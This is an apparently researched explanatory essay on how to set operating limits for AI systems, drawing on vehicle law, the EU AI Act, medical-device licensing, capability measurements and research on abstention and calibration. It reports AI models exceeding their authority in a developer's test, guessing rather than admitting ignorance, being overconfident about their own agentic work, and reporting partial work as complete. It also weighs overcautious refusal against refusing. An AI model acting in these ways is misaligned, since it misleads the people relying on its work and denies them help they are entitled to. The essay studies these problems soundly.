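### Britain's answer for cars that drive themselves

In *Benavides*, a jury had to divide responsibility six years after the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle much of that question in advance. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally, in specified places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring it. A company, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, then becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.

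The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, she commits no offence if the car runs a red light. The authorities can instead fine the company or suspend its authorisation. She still has to insure the car, remain fit to take over and make sure children wear seat belts.

The user becomes responsible again when she takes control, or when the car asks her to take over and the time to respond runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must keep driving itself until then, and it must still be able to handle the situation safely if she does not respond. Someone who sleeps through the request may therefore wake up in a stationary car for which she is legally responsible. The user's immunity while the car drives itself also does not apply if she has tampered with the system.

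The Act would not have changed McGee's position, because Autopilot needed a driver to watch the road and so could not have qualified as self-driving. He would have remained the driver throughout. The Act's sharp division therefore leaves out the systems that cause the most confusion about who is in charge. The Act does address one source of that confusion, by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without monitoring. NHTSA had criticised the name "Autopilot" for much the same reason.

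Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must pay the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. If the accident was wholly due to the negligence of the person in charge in letting the vehicle start driving itself when that was not appropriate, the insurer owes that person nothing but must still pay any bystanders.

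## How are operating limits set for AI systems other than vehicles?

For systems that price insurance or screen job applicants, the law relies mainly on the developer's written statement of what the system is for. These systems have no visible boundary like the one a car can often detect when it is leaving the motorway.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases its rules for "high-risk" systems on that statement. An annex to the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

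The annex does not mention insurance claims, so these rules probably don't cover a private insurer's claims system. They would apply if the insurer delegated the pricing of its health policies, even though wrongly refusing someone a scan can do her far more harm than overcharging her.

### What the developer has to state

The Act calls the developer a "provider" and defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Regulators look for this purpose in the provider's advertising as well as in its instructions and technical documents. A company that promotes a pricing tool for customers of all ages can't easily rely on a line in the manual that restricts the tool's use to customers under 70.

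Under Article 9, the provider must assess the risks of using the system as intended and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. It must reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the developer of the pricing tool expects insurers to use it for 75-year-olds, it should consider making the software reject those applications. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* similarly argued that warning drivers about Autopilot's limits was a poor substitute for preventing its use outside them.

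Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and which foreseeable misuses are dangerous. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26, the insurer itself must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter because the adjusters Wagner imagines are free to overrule their claims tool but have no time to do so.

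If the insurer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the decision to delegate. Before an insurer first uses a high-risk system to price life or health cover, it must assess who could be harmed and set out how people will oversee the system and what the insurer will do if things go wrong. The article does not set a level of risk at which the insurer must decide against using the system.

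### When the deployer becomes the provider

If the insurer starts setting health premiums with a general-purpose chatbot it has for drafting letters, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The insurer would have to assess the risks, test the system and write the instructions that a specialist developer would otherwise have supplied. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, which can include giving it a purpose the original provider never assessed.

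The rule puts the duties on the company that chose the new use, but that company may know little about how the chatbot works, so the original developer must normally cooperate and share information. The developer does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is fair to a developer that does not want such customers, but it also rewards one that excludes every sensitive use in its terms and sells to insurers anyway.

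### When the rules begin

None of the duties in Articles 9 to 27 applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
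| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. This spares developers from recertifying old products, but it gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements.

A related duty, in Article 4, already applies. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An insurer could probably comply by arranging suitable training, even if some adjusters learned little from it.

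### A device with a narrow licence

For decades, medical regulators have limited products by intended purpose. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends a visit to a specialist or another screening in a year.

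The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only photographs from one camera model. It excluded pregnant patients, because the disease can advance quickly in pregnancy, and patients with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. In the main trial, the device detected 87% of the patients who had more than a mild form of the disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A doctor deciding whether to delegate therefore knows which patients the device is for and how often it is likely to be wrong.

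US law lets doctors use a device beyond its authorised purpose, which is known as off-label use. Suppose a doctor screens a pregnant patient with the device, although its authorisation excludes pregnant patients. The device finds nothing, and the patient loses her sight before the next screening. Off-label use is not negligent in itself, but the doctor would have to show that a competent colleague might have done the same, and could not rely on the authorisation. The device's developer has said that it accepts liability for the device's errors when doctors use it as labelled, so the doctor would also have given up that protection.

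*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) is a starker example, although it did not involve AI. A doctor used a balloon catheter in a heavily calcified artery, despite a label warning against this, and inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the limit of 8. The catheter burst, and the patient needed emergency bypass surgery. The US Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue the manufacturer under state law over the design or label, because the FDA had approved both. The ruling left the patient with little prospect of compensation except from the doctor who had exceeded the limits. The manufacturer's immunity came from the most demanding type of FDA approval, and most AI devices reach the market by easier routes that protect their makers much less.

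### Why general-purpose models are harder to limit

The eye device accepts photographs from one camera and gives one of a few results, whereas a general-purpose model accepts almost any text, image or file and may be used both to draft letters and to price health insurance. The model's developer cannot test every use, which is partly why, under English law, the developer is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that nobody has tested enough.

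Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at another that looks similar. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents handled the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. Both are technical jobs at the same company, and a manager who had seen only the checks would have had no reason to expect such poor results on the coding.

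New versions also change a system's operating limits. An American maker of a medical device generally needs the FDA's agreement to any change that could significantly affect safety, though it can get that agreement in advance. The developer of a general-purpose model can release a new version every few weeks, and each may handle customers' existing tasks differently.

Lawmakers can still regulate such a model by banning particular results. The amendments of July 2026 ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with an innocent purpose if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. This works because the forbidden result is fairly easy to describe, whereas nobody could list in advance all the ways a model might misjudge an insurance claim.

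### What two developers rule out

OpenAI and Anthropic set limits mainly through usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including insurance, medicine, employment and credit. It also forbids tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy has a similar list, which expressly includes insurance claims. It is stricter about who reviews the output. A qualified professional in the field must check the content or decision before it becomes final. The customer must also disclose that it is using AI. But these requirements apply only where the output reaches consumers, so they do not cover work that one business does for another.

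An insurer that let either company's model refuse claims on its own would probably break these rules. But neither policy sets a minimum review time, so it is unclear whether a doctor who approved refusals in 1.2 seconds each would comply. Both policies restrict tasks because mistakes would be serious. They give no error rate for claims and do not name the kinds of claim the model handles badly, so a customer learns almost nothing from them about where mistakes are likely.

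Advertising tends to encourage delegation. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* tells users that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence", with examples such as updating customer records and filling in a US tax return. It supports this with a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra never did, whereas an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time. This result is reassuring about obedience, but a model can stay within its authority and still fill in a tax return wrongly. The page also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so the model could still make many mistakes when updating customer records.

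### How long a task can a model handle?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a more general measure of ability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks an AI model completes. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person would need. The model's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. The model itself is often several times faster.

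In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

A company that gave such a model a hundred 27-hour tasks would expect it to fail about fifty of them. That may be acceptable if someone can easily spot the failures, for example by running the finished program, but a success rate of about 50% does not justify letting the model work unchecked.

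METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5, then a leading model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b was about 0.81. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates and applies its shape to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

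| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

Only GPT-5's first two figures and the 27 hours come from METR. The other figures are rough illustrations, since a newer model's curve may have a different shape. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

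*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the bottom rows. It reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A delegator who splits half-hour jobs into three-minute ones may therefore gain less reliability than the curve predicts.

The horizon also averages over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a system mostly fails at the same tasks each time, a company can find many of those tasks by testing and keep them for people.

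METR's figures for how long tasks take people add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these figures, as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time barely changed in that analysis, so METR's work is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly what a given model can do.

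The biggest difficulty for an insurer is that METR's tasks are tidy software problems with clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between fields, and has found that AI does worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with estimates from the internal work of two AI companies. He finds the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios are Naam's estimates, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, an insurer would be unwise to set its limits by a published horizon.

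### Limits a deployer can set for itself

If the developer does not state where a model works well enough, the deployer has to find out. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI described this duty early, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). Their first proposed practice is for the deployer or the user to assess whether an agent can reliably do the intended task in the conditions it will meet. They acknowledged that methods for testing agents were immature, and they offered their practices, which have no legal force, as a starting point for agreed standards.

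Proposals to borrow from vehicle law have focused on autonomy. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, divides AI agents into five levels and shifts responsibility from user to developer as the user's control shrinks. This would help a court decide who was in charge, but an insurer cannot tell from an agent's level of autonomy which claims the agent can handle. For the same reason, carmakers specify a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) separately from its level of automation.

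An insurer could write something like an ODD for its own claims system:

| | Inside the limits | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Approve a claim or pass it to a person | Refuse a claim |
| **Documents** | Complete and typed | Handwritten or missing pages |
| **Patients** | Adults | Children |
| **Treatment** | Routine scans | Urgent care and rare diseases |
| **Model** | The version the insurer tested | Any later version |

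The right-hand column lists excluded cases. The list is useful only if something keeps those cases from reaching the system, such as a simple program that checks the patient's age and the treatment code before the model receives the file. Relying on the model to recognise the exclusions assumes that it can detect when a task is beyond its abilities.

To decide what belongs in each column, the insurer should test the system on its own past claims. Public rankings are a poor substitute. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

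Doctors should first reread the test files and record the right answers, because some of the original decisions will have been wrong. If the system then gets, for example, 150 claims in a row right, that is fairly strong evidence that it errs on fewer than 2% of claims, since a system with a 2% error rate would do so only about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.048). But if the insurer picks the claims at random and a tenth of all claims are unusual, only about 15 of the 150 will be unusual. A system that errs on 12% of unusual claims would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 15 right. The insurer therefore needs a large enough sample of every kind of claim it intends to delegate.

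The insurer also needs to decide in advance what results will make it stop and review the system. Suppose testing suggests a 2% error rate, so doctors who recheck 200 random decisions each month should find about four errors. The insurer might pause the system if they find nine or more. This threshold would cause a false alarm about once in 50 months, and if the error rate rose to 6%, it would have about an 85% chance of catching the problem in the first month. A manager who sees the figures before choosing a threshold will be tempted to explain away a bad month, especially if there is a backlog.

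After every model update, the insurer should retest the system on the same claims, plus some new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the old set. It should compare the versions claim by claim as well as in total. For example, the new version might get only 8 test claims wrong where the old one got 12, but five of those eight might be claims for adults' routine heart scans that the old version handled correctly. The insurer would then need to move heart scans into the right-hand column before switching.

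Developers also withdraw old versions, so the insurer may not be able to keep the one it tested. If the replacement fails, human adjusters have to take the claims back, which is possible only if the insurer still employs enough who know how to decide them.

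## Can an AI system tell that a task is beyond its competence?

A simple program can keep children's claims away from an insurer's AI system, but nobody can write a rule for a problem they haven't thought of, such as a hospital's new footer. Protection against such problems has to come from the system itself or from software that monitors it. There are three warning signs to detect:

- The input is unlike the data the system learned from, such as a letter in a new format.
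- The system can't answer the question, because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer.
- A task with many steps is likely to fail before the end, such as collecting a patient's records from three hospitals when one of them rarely replies.

A system may be good at detecting one of these and bad at the others.

### Unfamiliar inputs

One common method converts each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar numbers. Software then measures how far a new document is from those in the training data and flags it if it is farther away than 99% of ordinary documents. An insurer usually can't see a general-purpose model's training data, but it can compare new claims with the claims it used to test the model.

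With that threshold, 1% of ordinary documents also set off the alarm. If 10,000 documents include 20 strange ones and the software catches 15 of them, about 100 of its 115 alarms will be false.

Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign of error. A new letterhead may be unfamiliar but cause no mistakes, while the footer that misled the claims system was one line in an otherwise ordinary letter. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was wrong about patients much like those in its training data.

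### When it is worth answering

The standard rule for abstention, which means declining to answer or act, comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, abstaining costs A and a right answer costs nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. The system should answer only if this is no more than A, which means:

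p ≥ 1 − A/E

Suppose it costs £5 to pass a claim to an adjuster, who always decides correctly. If a wrong decision costs £100, the system should decide a claim only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If a wrong decision costs £20, the threshold is 75%.

The system may lack information about how much harm a mistake would do. Two claims for the same scan can look identical even though one doctor is ruling out something unlikely and the other suspects cancer. Someone who asks a chatbot for the largest safe dose of a medicine may be curious or about to give it to a child. The delegator usually knows more about the stakes, so she should set the threshold herself instead of accepting the developer's.

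A higher threshold reduces the error rate but leaves more work for people. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the system is 99% likely to be right on 600, 94% on 250, 85% on 100 and 60% on 50.

| Lowest confidence at which it decides | Claims it decides | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Total cost if an error costs £100 | Total cost if an error costs £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% | £5,600 | £1,120 |
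| 75% | 950 | 36 | 3.8% | £3,850 | £970 |
| 90% | 850 | 21 | 2.5% | £2,850 | £1,170 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | £2,600 | £2,120 |

Chow's rule gives the lowest-cost threshold in each cost column of the table. An advertised error rate means little without the share of cases the system decided. This system reaches a 1% error rate only by leaving 400 of every 1,000 claims to people.

### When confidence is wrong

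Chow's rule requires the true probability that the system is right, which the system can only estimate. Calibration is how closely these estimates match the true probabilities. A well-calibrated system is right on about 95% of the claims for which it reports 95% confidence.

Suppose an overconfident system reports 96% confidence on claims that it gets right only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, it will decide them all, at an expected cost of £20 each, when passing them on would cost £5 each. An underconfident system wastes money by passing on claims it should decide. If it reports 90% confidence on claims it gets right 98% of the time, the insurer pays £5 per claim to avoid an expected loss of £2.

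A system needs to be well calibrated on average and also less confident on the tasks it is more likely to get wrong. The insurer's system in the earlier example is right on about 97.5% of all claims but only 88% of unusual ones. If the system reported its overall accuracy as its confidence for every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but with a 95% threshold it would decide every unusual claim itself. The insurer can test for this problem by comparing confidence with results separately for each kind of claim.

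*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different categories of answer. For example, an insurer might require more confidence for a refusal than for an approval.

### Learning to defer

Adjusters make mistakes too. If an adjuster is wrong with probability h, passing on a claim costs A + h × E, and the system's threshold falls to 1 − h − A/E. With an error cost of £100 and an adjuster who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 85% instead of 95%.

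Learning to defer trains a system to consider how well a human would handle each case. The training data record both the right answer to each past case and what a human decided. The system loses points for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the human's mistakes on cases it hands to the human. It therefore learns to hand over the cases that the human handles better, which may not be the ones it is least confident about.

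Suppose the system is 80% likely to be right about both a handwritten claim for spectacles and a claim involving a rare disease. If adjusters get 99% of handwritten claims right but only 70% of rare-disease claims, the system should hand the spectacles claim to an adjuster and decide the rare-disease claim itself. The insurer might reasonably decide that neither the system nor the adjusters are accurate enough on rare diseases, and send that claim to a specialist.

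The training is only as good as the record of human decisions. Adjusters who made those decisions while handling a normal mix of claims may do worse when the system sends them only difficult ones.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures how often AI models guess on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The rates it published in autumn 2026 varied widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%.

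The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it is not an overall error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results on an earlier version of the test that show the difference between the two rates. The middle two rows follow from the other two.

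| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | about 7.5% | about 19% |
| Declined or partly right | about 42.5% | about 18% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 15% | 51% |

GPT-6 Astra gave more right answers than Argon, but also more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalties that Chow's rule assigns to wrong answers and abstentions. If a partly right answer is penalized as much as an abstention, Argon is better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the penalty for abstaining. Astra is better where a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention, as in a pub quiz.

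A low guessing rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as the model that guessed least, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the newer version, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, but its guessing rate is about 57%. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable must be wrong on about 12% of questions, which is 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it doesn't get right.

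Developers' own figures may not be comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, so OpenAI was evidently measuring something different.

### What has changed since 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including questions that had unknown answers, left out necessary information, rested on a false premise or relied on outdated facts. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining from answering such questions. Training models to reason through problems step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

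*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It found that reasoning models had some internal representation of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it was not.

Models have since improved, at least in how they handle facts they don't know. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on its new test. Fable's net score of 67 came from a harder version of the test, from which the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon is a reasoning model but guesses very little, so reasoning training doesn't have to make a model guess.

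This evidence does not show that models now recognise a false premise or a missing detail. These problems matter more to an insurer than obscure facts do, because its system will often process files with missing pages.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

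Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so facts like this are hard to learn if they appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests encourage them to guess.

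They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with exactly 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 if it answers, the same as if it abstains. This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring. Nature published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

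Later work supports the idea that models have information about their own uncertainty that ordinary tests don't encourage them to use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. When the researchers then allowed the model to abstain, its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline.

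Telling a model the penalty for errors has worked less well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when the penalty rose, models' reported confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they still failed to abstain when they should have. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews similar results. In one, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. In another, a model trained with the threshold in its instructions still made decisions that were insensitive to it. Training a separate model for each fixed penalty worked better.

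The same review describes a simpler remedy, which is to apply the threshold afterwards to the model's reported confidence. An insurer could have the model report its confidence in each decision and use ordinary software to send every decision below 95% to an adjuster. The insurer would then control the threshold, but the reported confidence would still need to be accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right time but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

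*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and blames the architecture of language models, arguing that incentives "cannot create an internal sense of world, reference, or truth". But it concedes that incentives may reduce guessing, which is most of what a delegator needs from abstention. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another cause that better tests would not remove. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them.

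Some grading has begun to reward models for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 5% of a model's total score on not guessing and 10% on accuracy on the same questions. The fall in guessing is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, but developers changed many other things over the same period, so it doesn't prove that grading caused the fall.

### Predicting failure on a long task

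An agent can be confident at every step of a task and still have a substantial chance of failing it. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and the agent can't repair mistakes, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A model's time horizon gives only its average chance of success on tasks of a certain length. It would be far more useful if the agent could identify the particular tasks it would fail.

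*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each of three models, one copy attempted the task and another estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The table gives the estimates made after the second copy read the finished code.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
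|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Developers have since replaced all three models, so the size of these gaps may be out of date. The estimates were also poor at separating successful tasks from failed ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success would have received the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

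Drops in confidence during the work were no more helpful. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as a task went on, but by about the same amount whether the task was going to succeed or fail. An insurer that stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt good work about as often as bad.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer with the instruction found that another part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad work, so it did not help the reviewer tell them apart.

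Asking several models is not a reliable safeguard either. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Research tasks have a further difficulty, because an agent can abandon one line of search and try another. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent with low confidence midway could still succeed by changing direction, and that one with high confidence could still fail. A warning may therefore become reliable only near the end, after the delegator has paid for most of the work.

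*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training agents to report at each step the probability that the whole task will succeed, which is the right quantity for deciding whether to continue. Earlier work assessed whether the current step was correct, which is often a poor test because there may be several good ways to proceed. However, training agents to predict success requires many finished tasks with known results, and an insurer that has those results can also forecast from them directly. If its agent has failed to assemble a complete file for 40 of the last 100 patients with records at three hospitals, the 60% success rate is a better forecast for the next such patient than the agent's own estimate of 90%.

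## Should a system warn, refuse or carry on when a task is beyond its competence?

If an agent estimates that it has a 60% chance of assembling a patient's file, somebody has to decide whether it should start work anyway, report the doubt or decline the job.

Suppose a man with a heart condition has an AI assistant that answers questions about his medicines and can order them. He wants to add a painkiller. The combination could be dangerous if his kidneys are weak, and the assistant has no record of how well they work. The table lists the assistant's options, from the weakest to the strongest.

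| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Shows the same line under every answer, that AI can make mistakes |
| Warning about this task | Answers, but adds that the answer may be wrong because it has no kidney results |
| Request for confirmation | Prepares the order, points out the missing results and waits for his approval |
| Partial help | Explains the known risks and the danger signs, but does not recommend taking both drugs |
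| Handing over | Sends the question and his records to a pharmacist |
| Refusal | Declines and does nothing more |

The order reflects how much of the task the assistant leaves undone, not how well it protects him. Handing over works if a pharmacist replies within the hour. If the message goes to an inbox nobody reads, a refusal would be better, because he would know to ask someone else.

A system can also do part of a job and report that the whole job is finished. This is worse than anything in the table because the delegator has no reason to step in.

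### Unable or unwilling

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. Such refusals matter more as a model gets better at chemistry, whereas a refusal for lack of competence should disappear once the model can do the task.

The explanations should differ too. The man with the heart condition needs to know what information is missing and who could help him, but a system should not refer a would-be poisoner to someone with more expertise. If it declines both requests in the same few words, the man with the heart condition can't tell whether he asked for something improper or something difficult.

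### Arguments about refusal

One argument for refusing is that users are bad at judging what a system can do. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried their opinion of an AI from one task to the next, so someone impressed by the letters an assistant writes may trust its advice about drugs too much. Another is that the user may not be the person at risk. The man can choose to risk his own kidneys, but an employee has not agreed to risk her job on software her manager uses. And when an agent works unattended overnight, there may be nobody to notice that a backup is missing before the agent deletes the original.

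A refusal withholds good answers along with bad ones. It can also override a choice that the user is competent to make. A pharmacist who wants a rough second opinion knows how much weight to give it and gains nothing from a refusal. Some users have no better source of help. Refusals also become outdated as models improve, especially those that a deployer writes into its own instructions. An insurer that tells its system not to process handwritten claims may forget the rule and still be paying adjusters to read them years after models became able to do so.

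The weight of these arguments varies a great deal from case to case.

A woman who lives four hours from the nearest clinic asks a chatbot about a swollen, painful calf. Telling her to see a doctor is little use unless she also learns how urgent the problem might be. The chatbot can't examine her leg, but it can tell her that she may have a blood clot, that she needs a scan soon, and that chest pain or breathlessness would make it an emergency. It should need much more confidence to tell her that the leg is fine, because false reassurance could kill her, while a needless journey would take a day. Partial help is therefore better than either a refusal or a full diagnosis. The abstention rule also supports giving partial help, since the confidence needed to answer falls as the harm from not answering rises.

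A retailer asks an AI system to choose 40 of its 400 warehouse staff for dismissal by their productivity scores, and to send the letters. The system cannot know that one worker's score fell because she was pregnant and another's because his scanner was broken. The arguments against refusing are weak here, because the retailer has managers who could make the choice and most of the risk falls on the staff. A warning would reach only the retailer, which may save money by ignoring it. The system could reasonably organise the records and list what is missing, but it should decline to choose the 40 or send the letters.

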